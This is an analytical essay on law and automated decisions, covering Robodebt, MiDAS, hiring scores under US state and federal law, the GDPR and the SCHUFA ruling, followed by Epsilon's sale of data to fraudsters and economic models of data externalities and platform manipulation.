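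Citron wanted agencies to publish their code, test it against the written policy, and record how the software reached each decision. A test on a few students' files would almost certainly have exposed the fault in Robodebt's averaging. But testing helps only if officials act on the results, and the lawyers' warning in 2014 had not stopped the scheme. Publishing code also works better for simple rules like these than for a model with millions of numerical weights learned from data. The legal scholar Gilman goes further, arguing that due process, privacy and discrimination law are all inadequate for automated fraud detection in welfare.

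In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale extended the argument to private scores. A tenant score also applies one rule to thousands of people who had no say in it. They proposed letting regulators test scoring systems and letting people inspect and dispute their data and see how a change would affect their score. Louis, for example, could have learned whether paying off a card debt would have lifted her above 443. Such a tool could help people game the score, though, and a landlord has more freedom than a government to choose whom he deals with. That freedom is a weaker reason to deny people these protections if most landlords in a city buy the same score.

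### A score that teachers could not check

The school district in Houston, Texas, used software from a vendor, SAS, to rate its teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved, and it used low ratings as grounds for ending contracts. SAS treated its method as a trade secret and would not disclose it to the teachers or the district. The district did not check the scores itself. It would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score on request, because it would have had to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which could change the other teachers' scores.

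A teacher with a low score could therefore have notice, a hearing and a sympathetic official and still be unable to show that the score was wrong. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim for this reason. He did not rule that any score was inaccurate, and he rejected their argument that using the scores was irrational. He also left the vendor's trade secret protection in place. He reasoned that if a public employer cannot explain its decisions without revealing a vendor's secrets, it has to stop basing such decisions on them. The district settled later that year and agreed not to fire teachers over scores they could not verify.

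The teachers had a union to pay for lawyers and experts, but an individual usually has to accept the refusal. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions an Australian who asked how software had calculated rent subsidies and got no answer because the system was a vendor's intellectual property. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) argues that such secrecy is one of the main obstacles to holding anyone responsible for algorithmic discrimination.

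But most people do not need the source code. Cobbe and colleagues object to making the public study the models used to judge them. They think the whole process matters more, including why an organization uses the software and what it does with the output. The judge in Cahoo's case called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Its main rule was to treat people who did not reply as having committed fraud, which an official could have explained in one sentence.

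### Who pays for the missing procedure?

Officials in both schemes saved themselves work by shifting it to the people they accused. Under Robodebt, the department told people by letter to confirm or correct income figures that could be several years old, and many struggled to get payslips from former employers. The department had the legal power to ask employers and banks for this information itself, and did so after Amato sued.

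Nobody seems to have counted the hours people spent dealing with these debts. If each of the 433,000 people spent ten hours finding papers, waiting on the phone and writing appeals, the total would be 4.3 million hours, about what 2,300 full-time staff work in a year. None of that time would appear in the department's accounts, which makes it an external cost. The people least able to spare the time may simply have paid debts they didn't owe.

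Taxpayers bear much of the remaining cost. The Australian government is paying up to $73.5 million for lawyers and administration under the second settlement, on top of the compensation. The officials who ran such schemes have borne much less of the cost. In 2023 a US appeals court sharply criticized MiDAS but decided that the agency's leaders did not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*). Cahoo and others also sued the companies that had worked on the software, whose liability is a separate question.

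### Would a human official do better?

Officials wrongly refused people benefits long before they had computers, and their form letters were often no clearer than the ones from MiDAS. An official can also give a reason that isn't the real one. Due process therefore can't require perfect decisions or explanations from software, and the fair comparison is with what staff would have done in its place.

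IEEE Spectrum reported that Michigan reversed 44 percent of the fraud findings in which staff had played some part, against 85 percent of those the software had made alone. The comparison is rough, since some of the difference may come from the kinds of cases that staff handled. An error rate of 44 percent is still terrible, probably partly because staff had to follow the same rules as the software and treat silence as fraud. A human reviewer adds little without the power to question the rule. The person who checked Amato's debt, for example, could fix a date but kept the average.

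A reviewer with the power to change an algorithm's recommendations may still not use it well. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024), Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's advice whether or not it was correct. Their own simulations suggest that intervening also carries risks. Reviewers who changed only a limited number of recommendations could still have a large effect on the overall results, and the changes might reflect their own biases or a misunderstanding of the policy's purpose.

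In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had produced some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. These staff had other information about the family, whereas a benefits officer who sees only a mismatch and an unanswered questionnaire has much less to check the result against.

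Reviewers also need enough time. An officer with 240 cases to approve in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is probably not enough to find an old employer's phone number. In 2015 the US Labor Department told Michigan that an automated system may not make a finding of fraud and that a complete investigation must come first. The state later banned fraud findings based solely on mismatches a computer had identified. An agency could satisfy a narrow reading of that ban by having someone click "approve", but this would fall short of the investigation the department described.

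Software can keep a record of every step, which is an advantage over a careless official. Cobbe and colleagues propose that organizations record the whole process, including what staff did, so that a court or regulator can review it. Such a record mattered in Mendyk's case. A witness for the agency testified that an examiner had decided Mendyk committed fraud, but the log had the word "batch" beside each change of status, which meant that the software had made it. The changes came within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

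## What can people demand from a private company that decided by algorithm?

Kristen Mendyk could invoke the US Constitution because the agency that accused her was part of the state of Michigan. The Constitution does not normally bind private companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a privately owned electricity company in Pennsylvania cut off Catherine Jackson's power without giving her a hearing. The company was closely regulated by the state and had nearly a monopoly, but the Supreme Court still held that its decision was not the state's. The Constitution can bind a company that does what only governments have traditionally done, such as running an election, but hiring, lending and letting flats do not qualify.

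This section uses an invented job applicant, Dana, to compare the statutes that fill this gap. The employer uses a vendor's software, which scores her 2 out of 5, and the recruiter reads only applications that score at least 3. Dana stayed in her last job for two years, but the software's data show that she left after two months.

### What US federal law offers

The main federal statute is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It covers "consumer reports", which include background checks as well as credit reports. If Dana's score is a consumer report, the process should run as follows:

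1. Before getting the report, the employer tells her about it in a separate document and obtains her written permission, as JD Supra's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance* explains.
2. Before rejecting her because of the report, it sends her a copy and a summary of her rights, then waits a reasonable time.
3. If it does reject her, it sends a second notice, which names the vendor and tells her that she can dispute errors.
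4. If she disputes the two months, the vendor has to investigate, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it cannot verify.

Tenants and borrowers get a notice only after an adverse decision, meaning one that denies, ends or worsens access to something such as credit, work or housing. By then, the flat a tenant applied for may have gone to someone else.

The Act gives Dana no right to reasons or to a human reviewer. The second notice must state that the vendor did not make the decision and cannot explain it, but the employer doesn't have to explain it either. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does require lenders to give applicants specific reasons. But Pasquale's *Data Access and AI Explainability* describes the guidance on these notices as underdeveloped, and notes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require disclosure of the data behind many kinds of algorithmic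 lending.

Dana can sue a vendor that breaks the Act's duty of accuracy or handles her dispute carelessly, although the Act bars most defamation suits over the same information. In January 2026, a federal court in Illinois let such a case against three credit bureaus go ahead. According to Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026), a woman's credit report showed a growing debt even after her card issuer had credited the charges back to her, and she alleged that the bureaus had not investigated her disputes properly. Credit reporting disputes helped push consumer suits in federal courts to a ten-year high in 2025, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*.

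Some of the duties are harder to enforce. Most courts have held that only government agencies can act against a landlord or lender who fails to send the notice after an adverse decision. People who can sue may still lack the concrete injury that federal courts have required since *TransUnion*. State courts may be an alternative, but Fliegel and Simons (2026) report in *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* that California's appeal courts disagree about whether plaintiffs there need such an injury.

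### Is a hiring score a consumer report?

Two job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the vendor Eightfold AI on 20 January 2026. Eightfold's software scores applicants from 0 to 5 on how likely they are to succeed, and ranks them for employers by that score. According to the complaint, as summarized in Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the software also labels some applicants, for example as a "team player" or an "introvert", before anyone reads their applications. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold compiled this information without the disclosures, permission and chance to dispute errors that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires.

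The applicants suing Eightfold have to show that its scores are consumer reports and that the company skipped the steps the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. They don't have to prove that any score was biased, as the National Law Review points out. If Eightfold skipped the steps willfully, statutory damages for a hypothetical class of one million applicants would come to between $100 million and $1 billion.

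The dispute is largely about whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, a business that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. In MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company says it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use, and denies compiling files on applicants from outside sources. The plaintiffs allege that it draws on social media profiles and keeps an applicant's data to evaluate her for other jobs and to evaluate other people.

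A company that sells spreadsheets does not become a credit bureau when a bank uses them to assess borrowers. If Eightfold scores only what Dana typed into the employer's form, the comparison with spreadsheet software is fairly strong, although the word "evaluates" in the definition still helps the plaintiffs. If it adds information from other sources, or carries information from one employer to the next, it looks much more like a credit bureau. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued guidance in 2024 that took a view close to the plaintiffs', but withdrew it the following year.

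The case began in a California state court and has moved to federal court. Eightfold asked for dismissal in April, and MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) covers its last brief on that request, dated 9 July. Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still described the question as open on 1 October.

If the plaintiffs win, people like Dana could see the two-month entry and have it corrected, but they still could not make a vendor explain why a short job lowers their score by so many points.

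### New rights in Colorado and California

Colorado and California have rules taking effect on 1 January 2027 that do not depend on the Eightfold case. Colorado's come from the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which the governor signed in May 2026. It replaced a 2024 act that never took effect, after what Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes as mounting concern about overregulating AI. California's are regulations under its existing privacy law.

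The two states differ most over what counts as an automated decision. Colorado covers a score if it was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. California covers software only if it substantially replaces human judgment. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a California employer falls outside the rules if a reviewer understands the score, considers it with any other relevant information and has the power to change the decision. Nobody read Dana's application, so both states would cover her. If a recruiter had read it carefully alongside the score, probably only Colorado would.

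California also exempts many smaller businesses. Its rules apply to companies with annual revenue above about $28 million, those that handle the data of at least 100,000 people or households, and those that get more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado's rules apply to businesses of any size. Both states' rules cover decisions about work, housing, education, lending and health care, and Colorado's also cover insurance and essential public services.

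Colorado's act would not help some of the people described above. It exempts technology for complying with economic sanctions, which probably includes the name-matching that flagged Sergio Ramirez and Marco Fernandez. It also doesn't list shops, so a customer whom staff threw out after a facial recognition alert, as happened to Warren Rajah in London, would have no rights under it.

In Colorado, the employer has to tell Dana about the software before using it, but a prominent link near the application form is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the employer must describe in plain language what part the software played and explain her rights. She can then ask for the software's name and vendor, and for the types and sources of data it used.

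She can also have "two months" corrected to "two years", but Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* states that employers need not correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The reason for this exception is that a forecast can't be checked the way a date of employment can. A forecast that someone has a 30 percent chance of leaving within a year isn't false just because she stays. But the exception also seems to cover a score that is wrong because of an arithmetic mistake. And if all of Dana's data were accurate but the model gave too much weight to short jobs, she would have nothing to correct.

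Her remaining option would be human review. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output. These requirements would rule out the kind of check that changed a date in Deanna Amato's Robodebt file but did not change the averaging. However, the employer owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 10,000 applicants for 100 posts might argue that it bought the software because reading every application was too expensive.

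California's notice before use is more detailed, and Dana can later ask how the software processed her data and what result it produced. Businesses must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. But an employer doesn't have to offer either option if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants could do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. So Dana might get an explanation but no human review. The regulations do not mention correction, although California's privacy law has a separate right to it.

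Dana cannot sue under either set of rules. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce them. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before he acts. The legislature gave his department an extra $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department has other staff, but it seems unlikely to investigate many individual complaints.

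### Dividing the blame between vendor and employer

People in Colorado can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws, and the new act sets out how vendors and operators divide liability. Suppose Dana proves that the score discriminated against her and wins $100,000. If the court finds the employer 70 percent at fault and the vendor 30 percent, the employer owes $70,000 and the vendor owes $30,000. The act itself does not make either of them pay the other's share. If the vendor has gone bankrupt and no other law makes the employer cover its share, Dana could be left $30,000 short.

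The vendor is liable only if the employer used the software in a way the vendor had intended, advertised or agreed to. If the vendor sold a tool for scheduling interviews and the employer used it to reject people, the employer is liable. The act also voids contract terms that would make one company cover the other's liability for its own discrimination. Otherwise, a large vendor could put such a term into every contract. Insurance is still allowed. Since the vendor in this example has to pay its own $30,000, it has a reason to test the score before selling it.

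### Could the state rules be blocked?

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over its 2024 AI act, and the attorney general then confirmed that he would not enforce the act. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the lawsuit was still pending in early October. The new act takes effect on 1 January unless the lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

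President Trump has issued an executive order against state AI laws, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress can, but had not done so by October. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that the most comprehensive federal bill, still a discussion draft, would leave states free to regulate AI in employment. That would protect Dana's rights as a job applicant, but the rights of tenants and borrowers could be less secure.

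The older Fair Credit Reporting Act could also limit Colorado's law. It prevents states from adding to the duties it imposes on companies that make an adverse decision because of a consumer report. If the court decides that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, employers could argue that Colorado cannot require its own notice about them. Applicants might therefore lose some of their new state rights if Kistler and Bhaumik win.

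### How European law reaches the company behind the score

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not depend on whether a score counts as a particular kind of report. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

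The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap. In Germany, a bank refused a woman a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but it withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank could not have explained the score, because it had not calculated it. Each company could therefore have pointed to the other, as SafeRent and Mary Louis's landlord did.

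In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed the gap by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. SCHUFA therefore owed duties to a woman who had never been its customer. It also needed a legal basis for scoring her, which had to be her explicit consent or a valid German law because she had no contract with it.

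The same reasoning probably covers Dana's vendor if she applies for a job in the EU, because a score below 3 always led to rejection. It would help her less if recruiters often picked people with low scores.

A second ruling, in February 2025, dealt with what the scorer must explain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria assessed her as a poor risk. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to know which of her personal data the bureau had used and how. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complicated formula would not. Dana, for example, could be told that she would have scored 3.4 if her last job had lasted two years. If the bureau claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how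 much the woman may see.

Anyone who thinks a company has broken these rules can complain to a data protection authority or go to court. The company normally has a month to answer a request for information. Under a separate 2023 ruling, people can claim compensation for small and intangible harms, but they have to show that the harm occurred.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human made the decision. The system's operator must provide the explanation. The right covers uses that the Act classifies as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

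Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would postpone the rules on high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. Goodwin mentions a political agreement on delay in May 2026. The postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before they apply. The Commission also proposed relaxing Article 22, so that companies could call an automated decision necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it. The May agreement did not cover that proposal.

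The table shows what Dana would get under each set of rules, assuming that they cover her.

| | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Colorado | California | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | Separate document, and she must agree | Yes, but a public link is enough | Yes, with more detail | Yes |
| Reasons | None from the employer | The part the software played, within 30 days | How the software used her data, on request | How the software used her data, on request |
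| Correction of the two months | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the general privacy law | Yes |
| Human review | No | If commercially reasonable | Perhaps not in hiring | Usually |
| Who can enforce it | Dana and regulators | Attorney general | State regulators | Dana and regulators |

### Do the new rules ask too much or too little?

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January, and his interim draft of 6 October drew objections from both sides. Under the draft, a score is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at it and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even to a skilled recruiter who looked at the score but reached the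 same view independently, and this would happen more often the more accurate the software was.

That is a fair criticism of the presumption as evidence, but the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter reviewed the application independently. Without the presumption, Dana would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking, and the employer holds nearly all the evidence.

The Chamber also objects to a requirement to name data sources, including data brokers and former employers. It wants companies to disclose only categories, such as "public records", because a large employer may not be able to trace every supplier its vendors use. Compliance could be expensive, but a category doesn't help Dana much. If she can't find out which company supplied the wrong date, the same error may reappear in her next application.

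The draft would also entitle Dana to see her score, and the Chamber warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. That risk is more plausible for fraud detection than for hiring, because a criminal can learn a lot by testing many false identities, while Dana has only one score. The Chamber wants at least another 12 months before the rules apply. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups from technology, banking and other industries also raised possible conflicts with existing laws.

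Consumer groups have the opposite worry. In a joint comment on the draft, the privacy organization EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the rules a positive step but argued that operators could use several provisions to evade responsibility. The act itself leaves room for this. An employer can cite cost as a reason not to provide human review, and it can withhold trade secrets as long as it tells the applicant. The applicant cannot sue if the employer gets either of these wrong.

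### When thousands of people have the same problem

Each of these rights applies to one decision about one person. Suppose a vendor's model undervalues people who have changed their surname, because it fails to find their earlier jobs, and 100 employers using it reject 2,000 suitable applicants. A successful review would help one applicant but leave the faulty model in place for the rest, as with the Robodebt appeals.

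A right to correct personal data would have done very little for borrowers affected by a 2022 error at the credit bureau Equifax. For three weeks, a coding mistake caused Equifax to send lenders wrong credit scores. Equifax said fewer than 300,000 people's scores had moved by 25 points or more. The error was almost impossible to notice from a single file. A borrower who checked her credit report could have found every entry correct, because the mistake was in the calculation, and her score would have looked plausible too. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports that the company agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action.

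Discrimination is hard to see for a similar reason. Dana might learn from an explanation that she lost a point for a gap in her employment, but not that the same rule rejects women twice as often as men. Somebody has to compare the results for thousands of applicants to discover that.

Pasquale argues that individual rights can still help because people can pool what they learn. Unions, journalists and campaign groups already use requests for personal data to expose troubling practices, and gig workers have used them to reduce their disadvantage against the companies. He also thinks economic studies of data protection tend to count the costs carefully but the benefits only occasionally. If 200 of the 2,000 applicants sent their explanations to a union, it might well spot the surnames. But somebody has to organize this, and rejected applicants usually don't know one another. The GDPR makes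 it somewhat easier by letting people authorize a nonprofit to complain or sue for them.

It also matters which company has to fix the error. If Dana corrects her record with one employer, the other 99 may still receive the old version from the vendor. The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the *SCHUFA* ruling can both put the duty on the company that produced the report or score, so that one correction also reaches later decisions. Colorado law gives applicants rights against the employer and mainly requires the vendor to give its customers documentation.

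The Colorado act that never took effect would have required vendors and operators to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and to assess the effects of their systems, whether or not anyone complained. A company with those duties might have found the surname problem before rejecting anybody. It would also have had to pay to look for problems even when there were none, and the costs of such duties were among the reasons businesses wanted the act replaced.

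## How do these systems make people easier to manipulate?

The rights Dana gained in Colorado and Europe mostly concern decisions that go against her. They do less to protect someone a system targets because she is likely to accept an offer. A company that can predict who will repay a loan can use similar methods to predict who will fall for a bad offer, and the people it targets may never learn why they received it.

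### Hidden influence or careless influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions. Persuasion and coercion are both open. Persuading someone means offering reasons they can weigh, and coercing them means making every other choice unacceptable. Manipulating them means getting around their judgment, usually by exploiting a weakness without their noticing.

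Suppose a lender wants a man to take out an expensive loan. The lender persuades him if it shows him the interest rate and argues that using the money to repair his car will save his job. It coerces him if it threatens to tell his employer about an old debt unless he borrows. It manipulates him if its software detects that he borrows impulsively after losing a bet, and it sends him the offer just after a loss, presented as a "reward for loyal customers".

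According to a rival account, manipulation can be open. A son can manipulate his mother by sulking until she lends him money, even if she knows exactly what he is doing. On this account, manipulation is careless influence, meaning that the influencer uses whatever works and does not care whether it helps the other person see good reasons.

The rival account fits software better in one respect, because a system trained to raise sales keeps whichever message sells, even if nobody at the company intends to hide anything. Disclosure is also a problem for the hidden-influence account. If the lender mentions its timing methods on page 30 of a privacy policy, the influence is arguably no longer covert, though it works just as well. But "careless" may cover too much, since even a catchy tune in a soap advertisement can influence people without giving them a reason to buy the soap.

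### How Epsilon found people who would answer scam letters

Epsilon Data Management, one of the world's largest marketing companies, sold its clients lists of people likely to respond to their mailings. In 2021, the company admitted that employees in one unit had knowingly sold such lists to fraudsters from July 2008 to July 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. The fraudsters sent mass-produced letters telling people that they had won a large prize or could have a personalized psychic service, and asking them to pay a fee to receive it. People who paid got nothing of value.

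Epsilon produced the lists in three steps:

1. It collected records of transactions from its clients, who included charities as well as other fraudsters.
2. It used algorithms to predict new "responsive buyers" from these records, in a database of 100 million US households.
3. It sold the names and addresses of the people most likely to respond.

A good list of targets can make a fraud profitable that would otherwise lose money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a letter costs 50 cents to send and each person who answers pays $40. If one household in 200 answers, 1,000 letters cost $500 and bring in $200. If a model finds households where one in 50 answers, the same 1,000 letters bring in $800.

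Epsilon sold the data of more than 30 million people to fraudulent schemes. One client bought nearly 100 lists and took more than $23.7 million from over 218,000 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Epsilon Senior Executive and Sales Manager Both Sentenced for Selling Data* (2024). The average loss was about $109, but more than 12,000 of these people lost money to the scheme over 20 times. These repeated losses suggest that the lists included some people who were very easy to deceive. The figures don't show how many victims the fraudsters would have found with an ordinary mailing list.

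Epsilon's customers were the organizations that bought its lists. A victim could end up on a list because she had given money to a charity or resembled people who had. She had no contract with Epsilon and probably didn't know its name.

Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million, including $127.5 million for victims. By 2024, more than 200,000 people had received a total of $122 million. A jury convicted two former managers, and a court sentenced Robert Reger to ten years in prison and David Lytle to four. *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions* (Konieczny, 2026) reports that they asked an appeals court in January 2026 to overturn the convictions.

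The case is unusually clear because the letters were lies and Epsilon's staff knew about the fraud. If the clients had sold overpriced but genuine vitamins, the same lists would have been just as good at finding people who buy things they don't need, but prosecutors would have had a much weaker case.

### Is being easy to exploit already a harm?

Less than 1 percent of the people whose data Epsilon sold to fraudsters received compensation. Most of the others presumably threw the letters away or never received any. Whether Epsilon harmed them depends on whether greater vulnerability is itself a harm.

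Someone who copies your front door key and sells it to burglars seems to have wronged you even if nobody breaks in. You are less safe, and you will have to change the lock if you find out. A person on a list of likely fraud victims is also at higher risk, and her family may have to check her post for years. Whatever made her a likely victim is harder to change than a lock.

Counting the exposure also matters in practice, because victims may be unable to trace their losses to its source. Suppose a broker sells a list of 100,000 people, and each of them has a 1 in 500 chance of losing $500 because of it. The expected loss is $1 per person, or $100,000 in total. If only one victim in ten can trace the loss to the list, a broker liable only for proven losses will pay $10,000.

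One objection is that counting both the exposure and the losses counts the same money twice. In the example, 200 people lose $500 each, a total of $100,000. Adding $1 of exposure for everyone on the list would double that total without anyone being worse off. The Supreme Court majority in *TransUnion* took a related view of the people whose alerts the company had not sent out.

Another difficulty is that almost any knowledge of a person makes her easier to influence, including for her own good. A doctor who knows that a patient is afraid of needles can find a better way to persuade her to get vaccinated. The postal service could use a list like Epsilon's to warn the people on it about scam letters.

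Vulnerability therefore seems to be a harm mainly when the information goes to someone with a reason to misuse it. The harm equals the expected loss plus the cost of precautions, and any later loss should be subtracted from the expected loss to avoid double counting. On this view, Epsilon harmed the people who threw the letters away, but most of them only slightly.

### How one person's data reveal another's

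Epsilon could predict strangers' behavior because people resemble each other. For the same reason, nobody fully controls what others can learn about them. A data externality is the effect of one person's disclosure on what others can infer about someone else. For example, a man's genetic test can reveal something about his sister.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, model a market in which a platform buys such data. To see how it works, suppose Ann and Beth differ from other people in how readily they spend money under stress, and that this trait has a correlation of 0.8 between them. (A correlation of 0 would make one woman's trait useless for predicting the other's, and a correlation of 1 would make the prediction perfect.)

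The model measures uncertainty by the average squared error of the platform's best guess. If Ann discloses her trait exactly, the error in the guess about Beth falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between their traits. With a correlation of 0.8, Ann's disclosure removes 64 percent of the uncertainty about Beth (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64).

If full privacy is worth $10 to Beth, she has lost $6.40 of that value before making any decision, so she would sell her own data for the remaining $3.60. In the formal model, personal data are a noisy guide to the trait, which weakens the effect. If the noise varies as much as the trait, Ann's disclosure removes 32 percent of the uncertainty about Beth.

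Now suppose complete information about either woman is worth $6 to the platform, and Ann values her privacy at $3. The table shows what each of them gains or loses when disclosure is again exact.

| | Nobody sells | Only Ann sells | Both sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to Ann | $0 | $3.00 | $1.08 |
| Payment to Beth | $0 | $0 | $3.60 |
| Platform's profit | $0 | $6.84 | $7.32 |
| Ann's net gain | $0 | $0 | –$1.92 |
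| Beth's net gain | $0 | –$6.40 | –$6.40 |
| Total | $0 | $0.44 | –$1.00 |

The platform prefers to buy data from both Ann and Beth. Beth's data also reveal 64 percent of Ann's trait, so the price of Ann's data falls from $3 to $1.08. But the platform, Ann and Beth together end up $1 worse off than if nobody had sold any data.

This outcome depends on each woman expecting the other to sell. If neither expects this, $1.08 and $3.60 are too little for either to sell. When several outcomes are possible at the same prices, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform gets the most profitable one. If it had to pay Ann the full $3 to be sure she would sell, buying from both would earn it just $5.40, so it would buy only from Ann. Beth would still lose $6.40 and receive nothing, so her unpaid loss depends less on that assumption than her low-priced sale does.

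The effect on prices can be strong. In the noisy version, if two women both value their privacy at $10 and their traits have a correlation of 0.9, the platform would have to pay $5 for one woman's data alone but only about $4.44 in total for both.

Low prices for data are therefore poor evidence that people care little about privacy. VoxEU's *Can we have too much data* makes this point about studies that find people will pay little to protect their information. The amount someone will pay to protect the last 36 percent of a secret is a poor measure of what the whole secret was worth to her. *Too Much Data* also finds that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. Its possible remedies include taxing data sales and processing each person's data to remove what the data reveal about others.

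People sometimes gain when a platform knows more about them, although the model assumes that they lose. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) models a firm whose disclosures affect the prices that other sellers charge people who never dealt with it. These disclosures can help or hurt a person, depending on which side of a pricing threshold the person is on. Suppose a shop charges everyone $100, then learns from other people's data that customers like Beth will pay at most $70. If it lowers her price to $70, she can buy something she would otherwise have gone without. But if the data suggest that another customer would pay $130, that customer may be charged more.

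### When a platform profits from steering people wrongly

Another model from the same economists gives one reason people might lose. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) studies a platform that chooses which product to offer a user. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning their faults stay hidden for a while. One of the paper's examples is mobile games, which can attract players with sophisticated graphics and easy early wins.

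The user knows that some products seem better than they are, but not which ones. Without big data, the platform doesn't know either, so it offers the product she thinks is most likely to be good and switches to another if she is disappointed. With big data, the platform learns from similar users which products will seem better to her than they are. It charges her according to how good she thinks a product is, so the price rises as long as the product doesn't disappoint her.

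Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform rents out two games for a year. A good game is worth $30 a month to the user and a bad one is worth nothing. She thinks each game has a 50 percent chance of being good, and knows that half of bad games are glossy. A bad game without gloss always disappoints her in the first month. She therefore pays $15 for the first month of a game. If it doesn't disappoint her, she pays $20 for the second, because the chance that it is good has risen to two thirds.

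The platform knows that one of the two games is glossy, and therefore bad. The other has a two-thirds chance of being good. The platform offers her one game first and switches to the other if the first disappoints her. The table shows the average results over 12 months for each choice of first game.

| | Gloss never fades | Gloss fades after one month |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's revenue, plain game first | $233 | $240 |
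| Platform's revenue, glossy game first | $235 | $223 |
| User's net gain, plain game first | $7 | $0 |
| User's net gain, glossy game first | –$235 | –$23 |

If the gloss lasts, offering the bad game earns the platform about $2 more and leaves the user about $242 worse off. If it fades quickly, the platform does better by offering the plain game first, because the user would soon abandon the glossy one. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that the platform's extra knowledge raises its profits in both cases, but helps users when gloss is short-lived and harms them when it is long-lived. They also find that a wider choice of products can leave users worse off, because the platform is more likely to have a glossy one to offer.

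The result depends heavily on users failing to draw conclusions from what the platform offers them. If users understood what the platform knew, they could treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation and refuse it. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the platform might then be unable to use its extra information at all. They think most people don't understand what platforms can learn about them. That seems plausible for now, but they leave open whether manipulation would continue once users got used to it.

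The model also assumes that the platform recognizes glossy products perfectly and that every glossy product is bad, but Acemoglu and colleagues report that their main results hold when they relax these assumptions. The model alone does not establish how common long-lasting gloss is. A game that is fun for a week probably does little damage, but a pension plan with hidden fees could look good for 20 years.

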